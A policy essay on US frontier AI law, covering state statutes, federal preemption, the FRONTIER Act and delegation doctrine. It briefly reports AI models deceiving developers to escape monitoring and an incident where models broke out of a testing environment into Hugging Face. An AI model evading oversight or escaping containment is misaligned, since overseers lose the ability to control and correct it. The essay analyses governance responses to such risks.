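A state legislature has general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government or deny to the states. California's legislature could therefore write a new definition and attach duties to it, without first deciding whether a frontier model is a "consumer product" or a "device". State agencies still need authority from their own legislatures, but those legislatures have been much quicker than Congress to grant it.

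State laws must comply with the Constitution, including its protection of speech, and valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

The technology industry's main complaint is practical. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned about states defining AI products differently and about compliance costs that would fall hardest on small businesses. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" that act because Congress has not. Schruers's objection is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for the three frontier laws, which closely resemble each other and put their main duties on a handful of very large companies.

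### What the three laws require

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the three laws. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, the threshold Commerce proposed in 2024. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects its model weights, and how it decides whether to use a model internally or release it. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from one of several listed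 causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the starting date for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit rule for Illinois.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
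| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

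In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's law, they report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

These laws cover a hacking model that its developer never releases, while almost no federal statute does. If the model is large enough, the developer's framework must cover its internal use and the security of its weights. In California, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own published framework.

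### What they leave uncovered

However, the developer writes that framework, so a company could comply with SB 53 by stating that its engineers may use the hacking model under light supervision and then supervising them lightly. The Illinois audits will help show whether a company does what it promised, but none of the three laws requires its safety practices to be adequate to the risk, as Americans for Responsible Innovation has pointed out. The laws also don't let an official stop a training run or a release because a test went badly.

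The reporting duties are also narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 may not have required a report unless the models had also deceived OpenAI. A petitioner who wants near misses reported, as in the 72-hour duty suggested earlier for Commerce, would have to ask the states to amend their laws.

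Harms below the catastrophic threshold, such as a chatbot encouraging one teenager to hurt herself, are left to other state laws. Models trained with less computing power are also left to those laws, however capable they are.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that earns $2 billion a month takes in $1 million about every 22 minutes. The state could charge several violations at once, and a public lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine. But a developer that badly wanted to release a model could afford to pay.

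### Mozilla v. FCC

An agency that says it lacks power over AI weakens any claim that it can block state AI laws. In *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

The case was about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which let it impose net neutrality rules. In a 2018 order it reclassified broadband as an information service, a category it has very little power over, and repealed most of the rules. It also barred states from adopting rules that it had repealed or that were stricter than its new approach. The court mostly upheld the reclassification but struck down the ban on state rules, 2-1.

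The majority began from the Supreme Court's holding in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot act, let alone preempt state law, unless Congress has given it the power. The FCC could not point to any provision that expressly let it block state broadband rules. Courts also recognize an agency's implied power to do what it reasonably needs to carry out duties Congress has assigned it, such as regulating telephone carriers or cable television. But the FCC had just moved broadband out of those categories, so it had no assigned duty to justify using that power.

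The FCC also argued that Congress had declared a policy of keeping the internet free of regulation. The court answered that a statement of policy does not grant power. Finally, the FCC argued that nobody can separate internet traffic within a state from traffic between states, so state rules would inevitably interfere with a federal matter. The court accepted that this problem can justify preemption, but only by an agency that already has power over the interstate part.

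The majority still allowed the FCC to argue in a later case that a particular state law conflicted with a valid federal rule, if the law actually undermined that rule.

#### The argument on the other side

Judge Stephen Williams dissented. He argued that by letting the FCC choose between heavy and light regulation of broadband, Congress had implicitly given it the power to stop states from undoing that choice. Otherwise, a large state could impose heavy regulation on companies that run one national network, and the FCC's choice of light regulation would have no practical effect.

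Supreme Court precedent gives this view some support. In *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), the Court recognized that a federal decision not to regulate can sometimes mean that nobody should regulate, and that it then preempts state law as much as a rule would. But the decision has to come from someone with the authority to make it. An agency that could regulate exercises that authority when it concludes that no regulation is best. If it says instead that Congress gave it no power, it has not decided how much regulation is best.

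Other courts have generally sided with the *Mozilla* majority. The Ninth Circuit let California enforce its net neutrality law in 2022, and the Second Circuit upheld New York's cap on broadband prices for poor households in 2024. Neither decision involved AI, but both rest on the principle that an agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so, so the reasoning should apply to any agency.

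A refusal can therefore be useful to a petitioner. If Commerce or the FTC replies that its statute does not cover frontier models, the petitioner can send the letter to the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, who could quote it if that agency later claims it can override their laws. A refusal based on limited resources would be much less useful to them.

### The executive order of December 2025

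On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed four federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The attorney general was to create a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. The FTC was to explain when its statute overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the FCC had to open a proceeding within 90 days of Commerce's list on a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

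The order cannot preempt state laws by itself, because a president's instruction to agencies is not a law passed by Congress. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) told companies that state AI laws would remain enforceable until a court or Congress said otherwise. The order also asks for draft legislation to preempt state laws, which suggests that the administration recognizes this limit.

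Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the FTC's guidance, Commerce's list and the funding conditions, all due on March 11, had not appeared. Without the list, the FCC's 90-day period could not start. FedScoop reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had earlier told Congress that the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result.

The task force is a more serious threat to the states because it doesn't depend on any agency's power over AI. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) lists the task force's grounds for suing, including the claim that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. That claim has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most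 of the burden fell on farmers elsewhere. Like the pork law, SB 53 does not favor California companies over others.

A free speech challenge looks more promising for the government or a developer, because SB 53 makes companies publish statements about their own risks. Courts more readily uphold a duty to disclose plain facts, such as the size of a training run, than a duty to state an opinion on a disputed question. An assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion because it involves a good deal of judgment.

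Colorado scaled back its AI law before any court ruled on the challenges to it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which targeted discrimination by automated systems. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center saying the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already been revising the law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive, but the administration got much of what it wanted without winning a preemption case.

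### The FCC's question and the states' answer

Before the order, in a September 2025 inquiry about obstacles to laying cable, the FCC had asked whether state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" might effectively prohibit telecommunications service. Section 253 of the Communications Act forbids state requirements that have that effect and lets the FCC preempt them.

Industry groups urged the FCC to read section 253 broadly. Telephone and internet companies use AI to route calls, detect spam and repair network faults, so a state law that restricted those uses could make service worse or more expensive.

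Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia replied in December 2025. Two of them were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). States of Arizona, California and others' *Reply Comments* (2025) argued that AI is software, and that chatbots and shopping recommendations are information services that reach people over a network, so under *Mozilla* the FCC has no power to preempt state laws about them. The attorneys general added that section 253 covers only laws that actually obstruct telecommunications service, not laws that might, and that AI companies are customers of the networks. If any use of AI brought an activity under section 253, they wrote, the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who files a brief with citations invented by AI.

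The attorneys general are clearly right about SB 53 and its counterparts, since a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't stop anyone from providing telephone service. Their argument is weaker if they mean that section 253 can never apply to an AI law. Section 253 expressly gives the FCC the kind of power it lacked in *Mozilla*. If a state required a human operator to approve every automated call routing decision, the FCC could reasonably say that the law obstructed the service. It would probably have to preempt such laws one at a time. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, on the cable proposal, FCC commissioner Gomez (2026) reads section 253 as letting the agency preempt specific state requirements case by case and doubts that it can do so by a general rule.

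The FCC appears to have dropped the AI question from the cable proceeding. On June 25, 2026, it proposed rules based on the inquiry. They would presume a violation if a state or city took more than 120 days to decide on a permit, and would limit permit fees to the government's costs. The long summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) does not mention state AI laws. The last round of comments closed on November 5, and the rules were still proposals in early December. The FCC asked a similar question about AI in a separate proceeding on wireless networks. States of California, Colorado and others' *Reply Comments* (2026), filed there for 19 states in January, made much the same objections.

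The cable proceeding may weaken *Mozilla*. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports that a cable industry group has told the FCC that the agency can stop states from regulating broadband prices. If the FCC adopted that position and a court upheld it, the states would lose part of their best precedent.

### The FTC's theory about accuracy

*Mozilla* is a weaker argument against the FTC's attempt, because the FTC does have power over AI companies that deceive their customers. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2-0 to seek comments on a policy statement about what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.

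The FTC says customers expect AI systems to aim for the best output possible because AI companies have told the public that they do. By this reasoning, a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives its users and violates section 5 of the FTC Act. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that this could include a company that steers its model to comply with a state law. A state law that requires such steering would then require what federal law forbids, and would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as the example, although Colorado had already repealed the rules in question, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

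Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, objected in their *Comments* (2026) that the FTC "has identified no state law that requires deception". Colorado's new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to provide documentation and requires companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, housing or loans to tell the people affected. Both duties give the public more information. The groups also argued that a policy statement has no legal force, citing a 2010 D.C. Circuit ruling that stopped the FCC from enforcing an internet policy statement against Comcast. The FTC would also face the major questions doctrine if it turned a general ban on deception into a national standard for what AI models may output.

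The best answer to the FTC's preemption theory may be in the agency's own draft, which says that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them prominently that its system pursues another objective. If so, a company can usually obey both the state law and section 5 by making the change the state requires and disclosing it. The FTC could still argue that the state law is an obstacle to section 5's purpose, but that purpose is to stop deception, and a well-informed customer has not been deceived.

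The theory barely applies to the frontier laws. SB 53 doesn't specify what a developer's model should answer. A developer might train its model to refuse questions about pathogens because of its safety framework, but it has published that framework, so the steering is hardly secret.

After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to defer to the FTC's reading. A formal rule would carry more legal force than a policy statement, but the FTC has said it has little appetite for AI rules, and it would still have to show that section 5 supports the rule. Comments on the proposed statement closed on July 31. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still described it as proposed, and no court had ruled on the FTC's theory. Even so, a company's lawyers could cite the draft as a reason to delay complying with a state law, and a state legislator could cite it as a reason not to pass one. A federal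 statute would be the clearest way to preempt the frontier laws, and several bills in Congress contain a clause that would do so.

### Suits that need no agency

State attorneys general can act against an AI developer without a new AI law or a federal agency's consent. Every state has a consumer protection statute, usually with wording close to section 5, and the attorney general can demand documents under it and sue. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), and Florida went to court against the company in September. These cases work best when a company has already misled or hurt the state's residents. A settlement can require future measures such as outside testing, but an attorney general cannot write a safety standard for every developer, and the next attorney general may have other priorities.

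People injured by an AI product can sue for damages, and their loss gives them standing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including one that treated the app as a defective product, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A hospital attacked by criminals who used an AI model would have a harder case, because it would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and that the model, as well as the criminals, caused the damage. The prospect of large verdicts may persuade developers to test more carefully, but a jury decides only what one defendant owes for a harm that has already happened. After a disaster as large as those SB 53 describes, the developer might not have enough money to pay the damages.

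## How Congress could create the authority

Congress can settle whether an agency has a power by passing a statute, as it did in 2009 when it gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The drafting of an AI statute would matter a great deal, because developers would test its wording in court and officials could still decline to use the power it grants.

### A drafting checklist

Each item in the table would prevent a failure that petitioners or agencies have already met, or that an AI rule would probably meet.

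| What the statute should contain | The failure it would prevent |
|---|---|
| A named agency with staff and money | Every agency says another is responsible, or the responsible one cannot act, like the FEC without a quorum |
| A definition that officials can update | A dangerous model falls outside words such as "consumer product" |
| Express powers to require reports, set standards and stop a release | Developers defeat a rule under the major questions doctrine |
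| Deadlines | The agency lets years pass, as EPA did on lead dust |
| Penalties large enough to matter | Developers treat a duty as a promise or a small cost |
| A right to sue if the agency does nothing | A court dismisses the case under *Heckler v. Chaney* or for lack of standing |

The choice between "shall" and "may" can decide a case. The petitioners in *Massachusetts v. EPA* won largely because, under the Clean Air Act, EPA "shall" regulate a pollutant it judges dangerous. Congress could write that an agency "shall" decide, within 90 days of a serious incident, whether a model endangers the public, and "shall" require safeguards if it does. If the statute used "may" instead, the agency could cite its budget and decline to act.

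Penalties are safest from constitutional challenge if the government must seek them in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not fine people for securities fraud through its in-house judges, because defendants have a right to a jury.

The right to sue is the hardest part to draft. The Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty, and an AI statute could copy that clause. Plaintiffs would still need standing, which Congress cannot waive but can make easier to prove by giving the public a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters challenged the FEC's refusal to make a lobbying group disclose its finances. The Supreme Court held that they had standing because the law entitled them to the information. *Chaney* did not block the suit either, because the campaign finance statute expressly lets people challenge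 the dismissal of a complaint. A safety group could make the same argument if a statute entitled it to see test results, though courts have since become stricter about what harm the missing information must cause.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires of developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes another sponsor, Erin Houchin, saying that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She was apparently referring to the Hugging Face incident.

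The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with Commerce, and normally send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.
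- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports on its safeguards at least every six months.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The verification organization must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, a judgment no state law requires. A model passes the bill's test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's SB 53 does. Under that test, a developer could justify a more dangerous model by predicting larger benefits.

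Even so, the bill doesn't make it unlawful to fail the test. After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe the action it has taken or "intends to take", and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer can be penalized for withholding records or missing those deadlines, but apparently not for leaving the weakness unfixed. ARI wrote in the summer of 2026 that no existing proposal required developers to address their risks adequately, and on this reading the FRONTIER Act doesn't either.

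An ambitious official might try to fill that gap with another provision, which requires Commerce to set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks. If that phrase lets Commerce set a maximum level of risk, the bill contains a real power to set safety standards. Developers would argue that it only lets Commerce list the topics a framework must discuss. A court applying the major questions doctrine might well agree with the developers, so Congress should specify which meaning it intends.

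The bill defines a critical safety incident better than the state laws do, because it includes "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is harmed. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, although it does not define "loss of control". Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that earns $2 billion a month could afford a single continuing violation, since the maximum penalty would be about 1.5 percent of its daily revenue.

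The size tests leave a gap for developers without revenue. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on a hacking model but never sold anything would not count even as a "large" developer, so it would need no framework, auditor or verifier. It would have to report incidents, and Commerce could stop its work in an emergency, but officials might not have enough information to know that they should.

### The power to stop a model

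The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is the clearest power over a model in the laws and bills discussed so far, and it would cover the hacking model that never leaves its developer.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent to wait, the Secretary could skip the notice but would have to explain why in writing. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful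 violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

Anthropic would have been better off under these rules in June 2026, because Commerce would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and answer within 14 days a request to lift it. But the June controls lasted only 18 days, and the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it. Anthropic could therefore have lost its products and got them back without a court reviewing Commerce's reasons.

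The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. It doesn't clearly preserve a claim that a particular order was retaliation, the kind of argument that won Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. A judge might read the exception broadly enough to include one, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out an is-informed letter based on that risk, but not one issued for a different reason. In his June letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, so Commerce could issue much the same letter again and argue that the limit did not apply.

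### An office with many duties and no budget

Most of the work would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions and authorizes no money or special hiring power. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and what counts as a significant change to a model. The office would probably miss those deadlines because it would not yet exist at enactment.

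Unlike the Defense Production Act and the export control statute, the bill does not exempt the agency from the APA. It applies the APA's ordinary rulemaking section, including the right to petition. Because the bill provides that the Under Secretary "shall" write the rules, a court could order the office under *Norton* to finish a late rule if the plaintiff had standing.

But nobody could force Commerce to use the emergency power, because the bill says only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to reply. Congress could require a written answer within, say, ten days, and give the verifier or an affected state a right to challenge a refusal.

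The bill's one substitute for a right to sue the agency is to let state attorneys general who opt in sue developers directly for penalties and court orders. But they would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so an unwilling official might delay them by writing none. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would also put a state's case on hold.

The definition has a similar weakness, because Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^26 next year and 0.6 × 10^26 the year after, which is below the threshold. The model would be just as dangerous, but Commerce could not extend the law to cover it.

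### Which state laws it displaces

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws such as consumer protection laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

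The word "new" could undercut that aim. California might argue that SB 53 took effect before the federal law and so imposes nothing new. A court would probably look at the rest of the sentence, which also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, but the drafters could have avoided giving states this argument.

Timing is a bigger problem. The clause has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement before the federal one took effect. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

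### The June draft and the Senate

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June. It would have established the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests models, in statute, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The table draws on that summary, the Future of Privacy Forum, the LessWrong post and the text of the FRONTIER Act.

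| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main office | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized for 2027 to 2029 | New Under Secretary, no money authorized |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk |
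| How long | Three years | No end date |

The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The later bill addressed some of their objections. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI audits, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, citing its auditing rules and narrower effect on state law. But the later bill also dropped the whistleblower section, which was a step backward. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an employee could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

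Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, a duty of care could make it illegal for a developer to leave a serious weakness unfixed.

That draft soon stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the election. On October 7 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published six principles of her own. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she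 wants a federal role in testing, which the FRONTIER Act leaves mainly to private verifiers.

The House bill has also moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. No frontier AI bill had become law by early December. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

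Congress has legislated on narrower AI problems. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, and it puts the FTC in charge of enforcement. However, almost nobody in Congress defends the harm it addresses.

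### What each side wants

ARI sets six minimum conditions for a federal law. Together, they require that the government set binding standards that developers do not write alone, that models pass tests before release, that officials have a fair procedure for stopping dangerous models, that independent checks confirm compliance, and that any override of state law be narrow and depend on the other protections being strong. The FRONTIER Act nearly meets the condition on stopping models but falls short on standards and pre-release tests, so by ARI's reasoning it should not override any state law.

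ARI also wants the government to do the independent checking at first, because a private market for it does not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act instead depends on that market developing. A very large developer's duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for a client, so the duty never begins if no organization qualifies.

According to ARI, the three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's, whose main requirements include evaluations for severe risks, comparable public reports, outside audits and a condition on government purchases. The paper objects that these requirements depend on test methods that nobody has developed yet. That is a fair criticism of every proposal here, including ARI's, and a good reason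 to fund CAISI or another public office to develop the methods.

ARI opposes leaving standards to developers mainly because, it says, all three have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group with an interest in making that claim, but a company facing strong competitors would have an obvious motive to weaken its commitments.

A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on September 24, 2026. They want comprehensive federal regulation quickly, without preemption of state laws and with full power for states to enforce the federal rules, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The industry will resist leaving state laws in place, since a single national standard is the main benefit it would get from a federal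 law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on many state AI laws from a budget bill, so a broad override of state laws without federal safety rules looks unachievable. A law that imposes federal duties on the industry in exchange for a narrow override is more plausible.

Some people oppose any new federal power. President Trump wrote in September that the government already has plenty, and libertarian critics fear that officials will abuse the powers they have. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic gives that fear a factual basis. But without a new statute, officials keep their existing powers, including some they can use with almost no duty to explain their decisions. The June letter cited a risk without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, and it was nearly impossible to challenge. A well-drafted law could give Commerce less room for arbitrary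 action than it has now.

### The constitutional limit on delegation

Opponents could also argue in court that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

The latest attempt to revive the nondelegation doctrine failed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025). The FCC makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or maximum, and the challengers said this let the agency tax at will. Justice Kagan, writing for a 6-3 majority, replied that Congress had told the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for the program, so the agency could collect neither less nor more than the program needed. Congress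 had also described whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it should support.

The Supreme Court asks whether Congress has clearly stated the general policy an agency should pursue and the limits of its authority. It expects more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter. A statute directing Commerce to "regulate AI in the public interest" would invite a challenge, though the Court has upheld similar wording. The FRONTIER Act is much safer from such a challenge because it names the dangers, sets a minimum size for a catastrophe, and requires officials to weigh benefits against risks.

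*Consumers' Research* also supports the bill's use of private verifiers. The FCC relies on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needs, and the Court accepted this because the FCC supervises the company and makes the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier gives an opinion and Commerce decides whether to stop a model. The law would be harder to defend if Congress let a verifier's finding block a release by itself.

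Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. They would need two more votes to strike down a statute. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that the end of *Chevron* deference and the major questions doctrine had already eased many of the concerns about broad delegation. An AI statute therefore seems to be at greater risk of having its general words read narrowly than of being struck down.

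### How Britain dealt with a similar gap

A law that describes a technology too precisely can leave gaps, as Britain's Online Safety Act of October 2023 shows. The Act puts duties on services where users share content with each other, search services, and providers of pornography. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time does not fit neatly into any of those groups, even though ChatGPT had been public for almost a year when the Act became law. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search several websites, but not all.

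The gap became urgent in January 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, where users were sharing the images, but said on February 3 that it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images because of how the Act treats chatbots.

About two weeks later, the government promised to close the gap by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. It chose to let ministers extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content through regulations, instead of writing a new definition of a chatbot. The bill appears to have become law with that power in it at the end of April 2026, less than three months after Ofcom's statement. Chatbot companies will get new duties only once ministers make the regulations.

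A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it proposes, so Congress could not easily act as quickly. But Ofcom also helped by saying publicly and in some detail which chatbots its powers did not cover. American agencies rarely do this, but Congress could require them to report each year on the AI harms they believe fall outside their statutes.

### Broad or precise

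A broad statute can cover models that nobody has imagined, but a court may read it narrowly and officials may abuse it, while a precise statute is safer in court but soon out of date. Congress can reduce this conflict by specifying what officials may do and defining the covered models flexibly. The major questions doctrine mainly concerns what officials may do. If a statute explicitly lets Commerce require tests for hacking ability before release, a developer would struggle to claim that Congress never considered the matter.

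Drug law offers a tested way to keep the second part flexible. Chemists used to alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result legally until officials finished the slow process of banning it too. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

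An AI statute could work similarly. By default, the law would cover models that meet the 10^26 threshold. If tests showed that a smaller model could help people make biological weapons or break into hardened networks, Commerce could add that model for a year while it wrote a permanent rule. Developers would know in advance which abilities could get a model added, and a temporary listing would expire if Commerce failed to justify it.

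The power to stop a model should have the most precise wording, since a mistake could destroy a company or leave the public exposed. The power to request information can be broader because misusing it does less damage. If the next Congress can agree on only some of these powers, reports and mandatory tests would be the best to pass first. They would give officials evidence about which models are dangerous, and judging by the Senate's stalled talks, a power to block releases will probably take longer to negotiate.
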